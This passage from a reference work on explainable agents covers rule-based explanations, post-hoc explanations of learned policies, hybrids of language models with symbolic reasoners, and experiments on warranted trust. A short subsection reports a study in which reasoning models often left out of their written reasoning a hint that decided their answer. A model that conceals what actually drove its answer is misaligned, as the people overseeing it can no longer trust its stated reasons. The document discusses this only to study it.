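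The experiment compares the robot with a version of itself that lacks some rules, so it shows that missing rules damage explanations and that learned rules can repair them, but not that the method is better than another way of explaining plans. The fort game gave a similar result with 27 questions. When Dodampegama and Sridharan included the learned axioms, recall on "why" questions rose from 0.34 to 1.00, but scores on questions about hypothetical events were already perfect without them.

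For the household agent that works alongside a simulated person, Dodampegama and Sridharan chose 10 configurations at random and posed 32 questions of four types:

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Why not that one? | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Why this belief? | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| What if? | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The answers to "what if" questions contained no errors by this measure but left out about a fifth of the expected literals. The two 2026 papers on this agent give identical scores, so the scores probably come from a single set of results. The shorter paper, by Dodampegama and Sridharan, summarises a 2024 conference paper, so the results may predate 2026.

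### What the scores measure

All these scores measure agreement with a reference answer, so they depend on where the reference came from. In Sridharan's chapter, the designer wrote the reference answers. Mota and colleagues describe producing them partly by hand and partly automatically. In the household study, they came from saved answer sets, which contain the agent's own beliefs. If one of those beliefs was false, an answer that repeated it could still count as correct.

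A score can also be too low when two derivations support the same belief and the answer uses one while the reference contains the other.

None of the scores measures whether a person understands the answer. Two answers with the same literals get the same score even if one is much harder to follow. Sridharan's chapter reports no study with human participants and leaves such studies for future work.

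### A faithful answer can be wrong

Suppose the robot still has the rule about heavy red cups, and only its light arm is free. When somebody asks why it did not pick up a heavy red cup, it answers, "Because my arm is light, and the cup is heavy and red."

This answer has high fidelity, meaning that it closely matches what produced the decision. All three of the rule's conditions were true, and together they prevented the action. But the answer is wrong about the world, because the cup's colour doesn't affect whether the robot can lift it.

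A designer who knew this would include only the arm and the weight in the reference. The answer would then have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. A program that took the reference from the rule the robot used would include the colour too, and the answer would get a perfect score.

Leaving out the colour would make the answer true but less faithful. The listener would then expect the robot to leave heavy blue cups alone, but it would try to lift one and fail. The full answer is therefore better for predicting what the robot will do, although the shorter one is better for learning about cups. The full answer also lets someone who knows about cups notice and correct the bad rule.

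The robot could find the doubtful condition itself by removing each condition in turn and checking the broader rule against its ten stored attempts:

| Condition removed | What the rule would then forbid | Successful lifts that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Light arm | Lifting a heavy red cup with either arm | 1 |
| Heavy | Lifting any red cup with the light arm | 1 |
| Red | Lifting any heavy cup with the light arm | 0 |

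The robot has evidence that the arm and the weight matter, but none that the colour does. It cannot conclude that colour is irrelevant, because it has never tried to lift a heavy blue cup with its light arm. A good answer would be, "My arm is light and the cup is heavy. My rule also says that the cup must be red, but I have not tested this with other colours."

The wording of an answer can also show that the agent might be wrong. The household agent said it "predicted" that the person would find the water glass, which remains a true account of its reasoning even if the person never looks for the glass. Similarly, "because I have learned not to lift heavy red cups with this arm" shows that the rule came from experience and so might be wrong, which "because the cup is red" does not.

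Learning also complicates questions about the past. Suppose somebody asks why the robot tried to lift the heavy cup. Its current rules make that action impossible, so the program may have no answer set for what happened. As with the rule that a user added after the shopping robot had left the store, the robot has to answer using the rules it had at the time, so it has to record when it learned each axiom.

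## Symbolic explanations of learned policies and language-model agents

The robot with the bad rule about red cups could cite the rule that stopped it. A neural network controlling the same arm would contain no such rule. Its policy, the mapping from situations to actions, consists of a very large set of numbers, so another program has to explain afterwards, in terms of objects, relations and goals, why it left a cup alone.

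The result is a post-hoc explanation that is not guaranteed to agree with the network, so researchers have to measure its fidelity. They can test whether the explanation is true of the agent's environment, whether the explaining model predicts the agent's next action, or whether the agent is likely to act on the intention given in the explanation. An explanation can pass any of these tests even if something else caused the network's action.

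### Missing preconditions in the user's own terms

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that explains an agent's plan using concepts the user has named. In one example, from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key, and a user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The program tries this in the game and finds that walking into the skull fails, but it still has to explain the failure in terms the user knows.

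The user lists concepts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". For each one, the researchers train a classifier that detects whether the concept holds in a given state of the game. They also add the negation of each concept. The program then looks for something that the failed action needed:

1. List every concept that was absent when the action failed.
2. Collect nearby states by taking random walks from the agent's plan or the user's alternative.
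3. Whenever the action works in one of these states, cross out every concept absent from that state, since the action evidently does not need it.
4. Give a remaining concept as the missing precondition. If none remains, report that the vocabulary is too small.

Suppose that a neural network controls the block robot, and somebody asks why it did not lift the orange block first. When the program tries this, the lift fails. At that point the orange block is covered, the lamp is off and there is no pig on the table. Lifting the orange block works in two sampled states:

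| Sampled state | Orange block clear? | Lamp on? | Pig on the table? | Crossed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | The pig |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | The lamp |

Only "orange block clear" remains, so the program gives that as the reason. If the lamp had been on in both samples, the program could not have ruled it out, just as the robot in the previous section could not rule out the cup's colour.

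The program also calculates how confident it should be. A concept that is present whenever the action works may be a precondition, or it may just be common. Let π be the initial probability that it is a precondition, and p the share of all states in which it appears. If the classifiers make no mistakes, the probability after one successful action is:

```
confidence  =  π / (π + p × (1 − π))
```

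With π at 0.5, a concept that appears in 10% of states reaches 0.91 after one success. A concept that appears in 95% of states reaches only 0.51 after one success and 0.63 after ten.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four failed alternatives in *Montezuma's Revenge* and on three versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, and the search found the correct explanation every time. The lowest confidence was 0.511, for a very common concept. The program still chose that concept because it had eliminated all the others after about 100 samples. The 0.511 figure understates the evidence if the real precondition is certain to be on the list, but is a useful warning if it might be missing.

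When the alternative works but costs more, the program gives the cost as the reason instead. For example, its explanation could be that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. This minimum comes from sampled states, so it would be wrong if the attack cost less in even one state outside the sample.

The explanations also helped people solve a Sokoban puzzle. Participants who saw missing preconditions took 44 seconds on average, while those who saw heatmaps of the important parts of the image took 134 seconds.

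This shows that the explanations are true of the games, but not that they give the policy's reasons. The skull blocks the way, which is a good reason to jump, but a network that had learned to jump at that spot with or without a skull would get the same explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent makes sound decisions given its own model of the task, and a policy with a bad habit would violate that assumption.

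### A causal graph of actions and their effects

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, which is known as reinforcement learning. Their main example plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A person first draws a graph of which variables affect which others, and labels each arrow with the action involved. Part of it looks like this:

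```
build supply depot → supply depots ┐
                                   ├─ train units → army size ─ attack → destroyed units
build barracks     → barracks      ┘                                     and buildings
```

The person supplies only the arrows, and a regression program estimates the size of each effect from the agent's recorded experience as it trains. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows to the variables that earn rewards, then reports the first and last links of the chain. To answer "why not?", it does the same for the alternative action and reports the difference.

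In one example, the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and somebody asks why it did not build barracks. The program compares the current state with a hypothetical one in which barracks would be the better choice, and which has three supply depots. It replies that building a supply depot is more desirable, because the agent wants more depots in order to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence leaves out the most useful part, which is that the agent has one depot and would want three before building barracks. (The published definition also does not seem to produce the figure of three, since it simulates only the variables that barracks affect.)

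Madumal and colleagues test fidelity by using the equations to predict the agent's next action. For each equation, the program calculates how much the variable would change, and it predicts the action with the largest change. The table gives the results with linear regression, and adds the accuracy of choosing at random:

| Task | Actions | Correct predictions | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 25% |
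| Cartpole | 2 | 83.8% | 50% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 69.7% | 33% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 68.4% | 25% |
| Taxi | 6 | 68.2% | 17% |
| Bipedal Walker | Continuous | 56.9% | n/a |

Random choice is a weak baseline. If an agent repeats one action 90% of the time, a program that always predicts that action will be right 90% of the time without explaining anything. Madumal and colleagues do not report a comparison with such a program. The high score for StarCraft II is still encouraging, because they attribute it to the game's clear causal structure. But a wrong prediction about the Taxi agent, for example, could come from the graph, the equations or the assumption that the agent prefers the largest change.

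They also asked 120 people to predict what the StarCraft agent would do next. Those who had seen the causal explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 on average, compared with 8.5 for those who had seen no explanations. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching.

The method's main weakness is that somebody has to draw the graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) removes this step by learning the arrows from data, and it also handles continuous actions. But it still requires somebody to specify the variables, so it cannot start from raw images.

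### Intentions inferred from behaviour

Both of these methods need a simulator or the agent's training data, and an outside auditor may have neither. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) needs only a record of the agent's states and actions.

They describe each state with predicates that people can read, such as "holding soup". They then count how often the agent takes each action in each state and where it ends up, which gives a graph of states with probabilities on the arrows. The auditor proposes desires that the agent might have, each consisting of an action and the states in which it would be desirable. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire d from state s is the probability that it will eventually do so:

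```
I_d(s)  =  the sum, over every path from s to a state where d can be fulfilled,
           of P(path) × P(the agent then takes the desired action)
```

The test environment is *Overcooked*, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup. Suppose an agent holding soup walks to the serving counter 80% of the time, and serves the soup 90% of the time once it gets there. Otherwise it never serves the soup. Its intention to serve is 0.9 at the counter and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 before it gets there.

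The auditor also chooses a threshold, below which the program does not attribute an intention. If the agent spends 10% of its time holding soup away from the counter, 8% at the counter, and the rest in states with a low probability of serving, the choice has these effects:

| Threshold | Time with an attributed intention | Average probability of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 90% |

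Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the first measure interpretability and the second reliability. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

The graphs were built from 1,500 recorded episodes. With a threshold of 0.5, the best example was an agent that had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with a 91% probability of fulfilling it. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. An agent that acted at random also scored well on reliability, but it had an attributed intention less than 0.1% of the time, so the two measures need to be read together.

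The program calculates the 91% from the graph, not by counting how often the agent kept to its intentions in new episodes, so the figure is only as good as the graph. To check the graph, the researchers built a substitute agent that chose its actions from the graph's probabilities, and compared its score with the original's. For one agent, the substitute scored 108 points less than the original, which was the original's entire score. After the researchers added the other player's position to the state descriptions, the substitute did as well as the original, but the two intention measures barely changed. A graph's explanations can therefore score well even when the graph lacks information that the agent needs to play.

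The method is useful for finding unexpected behaviour. In one run, the program could not attribute any intention to the agent for about 80 steps, and the researchers found that the agent was stuck because its partner had not passed it a plate. The method is much weaker at answering "why not?" questions. If the agent never took the suggested action in that state, the graph contains no information about what would have happened.

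Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, apply the method to 830 short recordings of a car in city traffic. They include unsafe desires, such as ignoring a stop sign, so an auditor can look for bad driving as well as good. The data does not include the colour of traffic lights, so they treat every light as red, and a car that correctly drives through a green light appears to have failed to stop. One predicate in the state description records whether the car will turn at the next intersection, so a high intention to turn left is partly built in.

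#### The ladder of intentions

The "ladder of intentions" arranges explanations by level, from the designer's intentions at the top, through the agent's priorities among its desires, its intentions and its policy, to the executed action at the bottom. Each level causes the one below it, so a listener can move up the ladder by repeatedly asking why. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) aims to reach the level of priorities, for instance to explain that a car gave up a lane change because it put safety first.

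The intention score mixes what the agent chooses with what its environment allows. The soup agent scored 0.72 because it often wandered off. A second agent that always headed for the counter to serve the soup, but was blocked 28% of the time, would get the same score. Montese proposes a second number, the potential intention, which is the highest score the agent could reach if it always made the best choices. This would be 1 for the first agent and 0.72 for the second, so only the first could have done better. This work is still in progress and has no published results.

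### Questions about a search tree

Some planners leave more evidence of how they made a decision than a neural network does. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, simulates many possible futures, spends more time on the promising ones, and stores the results in a tree. The tree records how the planner reached its decision, but it can contain thousands of branches.

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An et al., 2025) uses a language model to translate a user's question about a Monte Carlo tree search planner into computation tree logic, which can express statements about branching futures. A program checks the statements against the planner's search tree, and the language model puts the result into words. If the block robot used such a planner, a user could ask whether rolling the ball would always make the stack fall. The resulting formula would be true if the stack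 fell at some point on every branch that began with rolling the ball.

The answer is better supported than one from a separately fitted model, because the planner used this tree to decide, but it covers only the futures that the planner simulated. If the planner abandoned the ball after three simulations, "the stack always falls" means only that it fell in those three simulations. Also, if the user's question is mistranslated, the user will get a correct answer to a different question.

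### A language model's stated reasons

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model generates new text, which may have little to do with how it produced the answer. Tudor and colleagues point out that this explanation may be a hallucination or may fit a different solution. In their system, s(CASP), every rule that affects the answer appears in the derivation.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like a derivation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that claimed to reveal the answer. When a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in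 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

Someone who read the reasoning to find out why the model gave its answer would usually have missed the hint that decided it. A derivation that omitted three out of four deciding rules would be useless as a record. Omitting a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false, however, and a model might report other kinds of influence more often.

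The experiment also suggests that removing the hint and running the model again is a better way to find the reason. Johnson's Debrief found its simulated pilot's reasons the same way. This test does not depend on the model's own explanation, but someone has to think of the right thing to remove.

### Joining a language model to a symbolic reasoner

A symbolic component can also take over part of the decision. How much the explanation then covers depends on which part:

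| Design | What the explanation covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model translates a request, and a reasoner decides. | The decision, given the translation | Whether the translation is right |
| The model supplies facts, and a reasoner applies rules to them. | How the conclusion follows | Why the model supplied those facts |
| The model proposes a plan, and a symbolic component checks it. | Why the plan passed or failed | Why the model proposed that plan |
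| The model decides, and writes down its intention. | The stated intention | Whether the intention affected the action |

Tudor and colleagues describe a chatbot that uses the first two designs. When the conversation turns to *Titanic*, a language model identifies the topic and s(CASP) searches for a related film. One of its rules is that two films are related if the same person acts in both, so it can suggest *Catch Me If You Can* and explain that Leonardo DiCaprio is in both, which anyone can check. But the language model also supplies some connections directly, such as that *Titanic* and a Batman film both have a hero who sacrifices himself for others. A derivation that uses this connection is just as valid, but it depends on a statement that the model either fabricated or reproduced from its training data, and the program has no way to determine which.

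In the third design, the symbolic component can reject the language model's plans. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) reviews hybrids of this kind, in which an explicit belief-desire-intention program selects plans and verifies their execution. Suppose a language model proposes lifting the orange block first. The checker rejects the plan and can report that the block is covered. The model then proposes moving the blue block to the table, and the checker accepts. The checker can report that this move was allowed, but it can't explain why the model chose the table over the green block, because it would have allowed either.

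The fourth design is the hardest to assess. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), some systems keep a language model's intentions as plain text, and others leave them in the model's internal representation. Plain text is readable, but it may not affect what the agent does. A researcher could test this by changing the written intention and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

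Montese questions whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents that contain language models. A policy graph would work as before, because it uses only observed behaviour. It could show that an agent usually ends up serving soup, but not whether anything inside the agent corresponds to an intention to do so.

### Symbolic from the start, or explained afterwards?

Tudor and colleagues argue that trustworthy systems should reason with explicit rules and use deep learning mainly as an interface to people. The best argument for this is that, for the part of the decision that the rules make, there is no doubt about whether the explanation matches the actual reasoning. If the conclusion is wrong, the derivation contains the faulty rule or fact, and somebody can correct it knowing that the correction will take effect. With a post-hoc explanation, a designer could fix whatever the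 explanation cited and the network might still make the same mistake.

Tudor and colleagues argue that programs can learn rules, in response to the usual objection that nobody can write them all. Given examples of birds that fly, one family of algorithms learns the rule that birds fly, then adds an exception when it encounters a penguin. Tudor and colleagues report that these algorithms are about as accurate as deep learning and produce rules that s(CASP) can explain.

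Tudor and colleagues report that their household planner's plans were more accurate and easier to execute than those of GPT-4o, which might, for example, propose eating "food" when the only food in the house is raw chicken. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers encoded knowledge for only ten tasks, partly because each one took so long. Each task is a description of the final state, and the planner stops when it reaches that state. Its plans therefore match the description by definition, but they are wrong if the description is wrong.

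Sreedharan and colleagues argue that an AI system must be able to explain its decisions in the user's own terms, but they take no position on how it should reach them. The requirement applies to symbolic systems too, because the user may not understand a derivation in the programmer's vocabulary. A learned policy can work from images or game memory that nobody knows how to describe in axioms. Requiring symbolic reasoning for such tasks could mean accepting a system that performs worse, which is a serious drawback when the stakes are high.

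Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add the practical argument that opaque agents already exist and their developers may not let anyone inspect them. An auditor who insists on a derivation will learn nothing about such an agent. Watching its behaviour may reveal that it ignores stop signs, which would be important whatever its internal reasons were.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on what the explanation is for. The concept-based method can provide a true statement about the environment, which is what someone needs to find out whether their own plan would work. But someone who wants to overturn a decision needs to know what produced it. Suppose an automated system refuses a patient a treatment because of her age, and a post-hoc program explains that her blood pressure is too high. Both facts may be true, and either might justify a refusal, but if she lowers her blood pressure and reapplies,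 the system will still refuse her. For decisions like this, a system that reasons from explicit rules has a clear advantage, provided it can make the decision well enough.

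## Whether explanations lead people to trust an agent for good reason

An agent that reasons from explicit rules can explain its decision exactly, but the person who hears the explanation still has to decide whether to rely on the agent next time. Researchers often give trust as a reason for building explanations, but more trust is not always better. Suppose explanations increase people's trust in the block robot equally whether its camera works or is broken. People would then rely on the broken robot when they should be checking it.

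### Trust, reliance and understanding

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. People can therefore trust a system that does not deserve it or distrust one that does.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues add in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that trust requires risk. The user must believe that something bad could happen and accept that risk. On this view, someone who watches a video of a robot and has nothing to lose can give an opinion of the robot but isn't trusting it. They also argue that people trust an agent to do something in particular, which they call a contract. A person might trust the block robot not to drop a block but not trust it to build a stable stack.

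Trust is warranted if it rises and falls with how reliable the agent really is. To test for this, researchers have to vary the agent's reliability and see whether trust follows. Most experiments measure something simpler:

| What researchers measure | How they measure it | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | They ask people to rate the agent. | People may not act on their ratings. |
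| Reliance | They count how often people follow the agent's advice. | The advice may have been wrong. |
| Understanding | They ask people whether they understand the agent, or test whether they can predict what it will do. | People can feel that they understand when they do not, and can predict an agent that they would never rely on. |
| Warranted trust | They compare trust or reliance across agents, or across decisions, that differ in reliability. | The result may not hold for other tasks, or after months of use. |

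Counting how often people follow an agent's recommendations doesn't show whether they follow the right ones. Suppose an agent gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, of which eight are right, and two people each follow eight of them. The first person follows the eight right ones and rejects both wrong ones, so all ten decisions are correct. The second follows six right ones and both wrong ones, so only six decisions are correct. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes two measures that would help. Researchers can count how often people agree with wrong outputs, or ask people to estimate the system's accuracy and compare their estimates with the true figure.

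### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known experiment on how a robot's explanations affect trust, described in *A tale of two explanations*. They trained a Baxter robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety locks. The training data was 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove that recorded hand positions and forces. The forces matter because an observer cannot see how hard someone is pushing on a cap.

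The robot learned two components from these demonstrations. The symbolic planner is a grammar of action sequences, such as approach, grasp, push, twist and pull, that predicts the next action from the actions so far. The haptic model is a neural network that predicts the next action from the forces on the robot's gripper. A third program combines the two predictions. Each version of the robot made 31 attempts on each of five bottles, two of which were not in the training data. The combined version succeeded significantly more often than either component alone. The two components' overall success rates did not differ significantly, but the haptic model did better on the bottle with the most complicated lock, which the robot had to pinch.

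For the trust experiment, Edmonds and colleagues recruited 163 psychology students and removed 13 who failed a test of whether they understood the haptic display. The remaining 150 were in five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, in which the robot opened a bottle once and failed once, but the explanation beside the video differed:

- One group saw the symbolic planner choosing each action as the robot worked.
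- One group saw the forces on the gripper in real time.
- One group saw both displays.
- One group read a short text after each video, which summarised why the robot had succeeded or failed. The researchers wrote this text themselves from the robot's action plan.
- One group saw no explanation.

The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted or believed that the robot had the ability to open a medicine bottle. Afterwards they watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted each next action from a list of eight, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019) gives the averages:

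| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic and haptic | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Symbolic | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Haptic | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |

Students who saw the symbolic display, with or without the haptic one, gave significantly higher ratings than those who saw a text summary or no explanation. The haptic display alone made no significant difference. The symbolic, combined and text groups all made significantly better predictions than the group without an explanation.

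Edmonds and colleagues emphasise that the component that most improves trust may differ from the one that most improves performance. The haptic model was important for opening the hardest bottle, but displaying it did little to increase trust. Adding the haptic display to the symbolic one raised the average rating by less than a point. They conclude that robots need some components that perform well and some that people will trust.

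That conclusion is troubling if people should trust a robot only for good reason. Students who saw only the symbolic display learned nothing about the forces that also guided the robot, yet they trusted it about as much as those who saw both. A company that chose its display by trust ratings alone could leave out the component that determines whether the robot succeeds.

Edmonds and colleagues treat correct predictions as a second measure of trust, because people trust what they can predict. But the two seem to be different, since students in the text group predicted the robot better than the group without an explanation, yet their trust was no higher. This is reasonable, because someone who learned from an explanation that the robot always fails to push down on the cap would predict it well but refuse to give it the bottle.

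It is also unclear from the experiment why the text did worse. It came after the video, contained less detail and used words instead of a moving diagram, and any of these could explain the difference. The evidence on trust is not very strong either. A strict correction for comparing all ten pairs of groups would require a p-value below 0.005. The significant differences in trust have p-values between 0.019 and 0.030, so they would not pass, but the advantage of the symbolic and combined displays in predictions would.

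Every group saw the same robot succeed once and fail once. The symbolic display raised trust by about ten points, although the robot was equally competent in every group. We cannot tell from this whether the higher rating was more or less accurate.

### Full, contrastive and missing explanations

Winikoff used an online survey to test the explanations of goals, beliefs and preferences described earlier, in which naming a foil shortens the answer. He received 161 responses and kept 104, after excluding 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers to two sets of trust questions were inconsistent.

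Participants read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a drone that helps with search and rescue. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and the third learned only what the system did. For example, when the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and did not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it did not have a mixer.

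The median trust ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, were:

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.5 |

(The paper gives the two medians for full explanations in one order when it compares them with contrastive explanations, and in the opposite order when it compares them with no explanation. Full explanations have the lowest median for both systems either way.)

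Contrastive explanations led to significantly higher trust than full ones for both systems, but neither kind led to significantly higher trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. In one of these the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and in the other the drone flies to a charging station.

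People did not always prefer the explanations that led to more trust. When Winikoff showed participants both versions, they preferred the full explanation in the two scenarios where it had lowered confidence and the contrastive one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. So asking users which explanation they prefer would not show how it affects their trust.

Winikoff suggests that full explanations may have been too long or complex. He also cites work by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, possibly because the explanations included things people already knew.

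The wording of the drone's full explanations may have contributed to participants' lower trust in it. In the last two scenarios the drone's task is to deliver supplies, but in the full explanations it says its task is to guide the first responder. The contrastive explanations leave this out. Participants rated the drone overall immediately afterwards, so some may have trusted it less because its explanation did not match its task. That would be a sensible reaction to an apparent mistake, rather than a dislike of long explanations. The mismatch would not explain the similar result for the pancake robot.

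Participants' general trust in technology also correlated with their trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38), so trust ratings partly reflect attitudes people held before they read anything about the system.

Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, and if they are, more trust is better. But he did not compare them with a less reliable pancake robot or drone, so we do not know whether contrastive explanations would also have raised trust in a bad system.

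### When the robot is sometimes wrong

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, varied the robot's competence. Participants searched eight buildings in a simulated town, and a robot scanned each building first and reported whether it was safe. They could put on protective gear before going in, but putting it on and taking it off each took about 30 seconds. If they entered a dangerous building without it, their character died and they had to start the town again, so the risk was mild but real.

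Half of the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen, so they occasionally reported that a dangerous building was safe. Some robots gave only their verdict. Others added an explanation, which could be their level of confidence, such as 78%, or a list of what their chemical sensor, camera and microphone had found. The second kind of explanation resembles a belief trace that ends in observations.

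The robots used a probabilistic planner and generated these explanations automatically from its beliefs and observations. In a companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), Wang and colleagues add a version that reported only the chemical sensor and the camera. The averages for the conditions that appear in both papers are almost identical, so the second paper largely reports the same participants and does not count as a replication. For the faulty robot, the results were:

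| Explanation | Trust (1–7) | "I understand it" (1–7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Two sensors | 4.28 | 4.46 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Three sensors | 6.07 | 5.71 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97% |

Adding the microphone made the explanations useful. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone could still pick up a suspicious conversation, and a participant who noticed the conflict would put on the gear. When the robot had only the chemical sensor and the camera, participants might learn that the camera was unreliable, but they still could not tell which buildings were dangerous. The confidence figure helped similarly, because conflicting readings lowered it.

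#### Did trust follow reliability?

Explanations made people's stated trust a worse guide to whether the robot was reliable. Without an explanation, people rated their trust at 6.39 for a robot that was always right and 4.31 for one with a broken camera, a difference of about two points. The difference fell to 0.50 with the three-sensor explanation and to 0.03 when the robot gave its confidence.

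Their decisions tell a different story. Wang and colleagues report how often people followed the robot's advice and how often they decided correctly, and put the rate of the robot's errors at 16.7%. From these three figures we can estimate whether people were following the right advice. All the quantities below are shares of all decisions:

```
advice followed        =  right advice followed + wrong advice followed
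correct decisions      =  right advice followed + wrong advice rejected
wrong advice rejected  =  (correct decisions − advice followed + error rate) / 2
```

Without an explanation, this gives (71.9 − 74.2 + 16.7) / 2 = 7.2%. Since 16.7% of the advice was wrong, people rejected about 43% of the wrong advice. The same calculation for each group gives:

| Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
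|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 43% |
| Two sensors | 81% | 41% |
| Three sensors | 91% | 66% |
| Confidence | 96% | 72% |

These estimates are rough because they assume that every group met errors at the same rate, although people who failed a mission saw some buildings again. But they suggest that useful explanations led people to follow more of the good advice and reject more of the bad advice. The overall rate at which people followed the faulty robot did not change significantly, so that rate alone would not have shown the improvement.

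Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. The trust questions asked about the robot's ability, so the higher rating is fair if ability includes warning people when a verdict might be wrong, but too high if it means only how often the verdict is right. This is why Jacovi and colleagues want researchers to state what people are trusting an agent to do. The distinction would matter if someone who rated their trust in the robot at 6.15 stopped listening to its confidence figures, perhaps because they were in a hurry, since they would then be relying on a verdict that was wrong one time in six.

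Explanations from the reliable robot made no significant difference to anything Wang and colleagues measured. People followed its advice 93.4% of the time without an explanation and 87.8% of the time with a confidence figure. This difference may be due to chance, but it is plausible that people second-guess correct advice when the robot reports some uncertainty.

The comparison has two weaknesses. According to the companion paper, the no-explanation and two-sensor groups took part in a first round, and the researchers added the more useful explanations in a second, so the groups that differed most took part at different times. The researchers also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations. If those people gave up because the explanations were tedious, excluding them would make the explanations look better than they are.

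### Later work on appropriate reliance

In recent research, "appropriate reliance" means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The older question of whether explanations raise trust at all has a fairly clear answer. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. However, if trust alone is the measure, the higher rating for the robot with the broken camera counts as a success.

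*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with AI systems and could decide when to delegate. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The paper also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations improve reliance more when they show where and why the AI might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general. This fits the microphone result, because people need something they can check against the particular verdict.

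*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports an earlier finding that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Winikoff's results, by contrast, the longer explanations led to less trust. The two findings are compatible, since an explanation may gain trust by looking thorough or lose it by being tedious, and neither reaction depends on whether the answer is right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites research in which explanations that made clear how the model's reasoning differed from the person's helped people judge their own performance and delegate better.

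All of this concerns systems that give advice. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust studies systems that recommend or inform, not ones that act. When an agent sends an email, the user has to judge both whether the email is correct and whether the agent should have sent it. In Wang and colleagues' town, people heard the explanation before they entered the building. But someone who wants to know why the block robot lifted the blue block usually asks when the block is already in the air, and the answer can then affect only what they let the robot do next.

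The experiments were also short. Wang and colleagues' participants completed three missions in a session of about 90 minutes, and Edmonds and colleagues' students watched a few videos. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that the main concern is people who come to trust a robot too much after many routine handovers, a problem that a single session cannot reveal. The robot's hardware may wear out while its user grows more confident because nothing has gone wrong. The paper recommends repeated sessions and relying more on evidence from behaviour than from attitudes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as open questions whether people judge an agent's reliability accurately and whether their judgement improves with experience.

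None of these experiments tested the explanations in this reference on an agent with a bad rule, though such a test would be fairly easy to design. One group would work with a robot that has the correct rule about heavy cups, and another with a robot that has wrongly learned that colour matters too. Half of each group would receive explanations. The researchers would then check whether people let the robot try the cups it can lift and stop it from trying heavy blue ones.

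### From explanation to trust, one premise at a time

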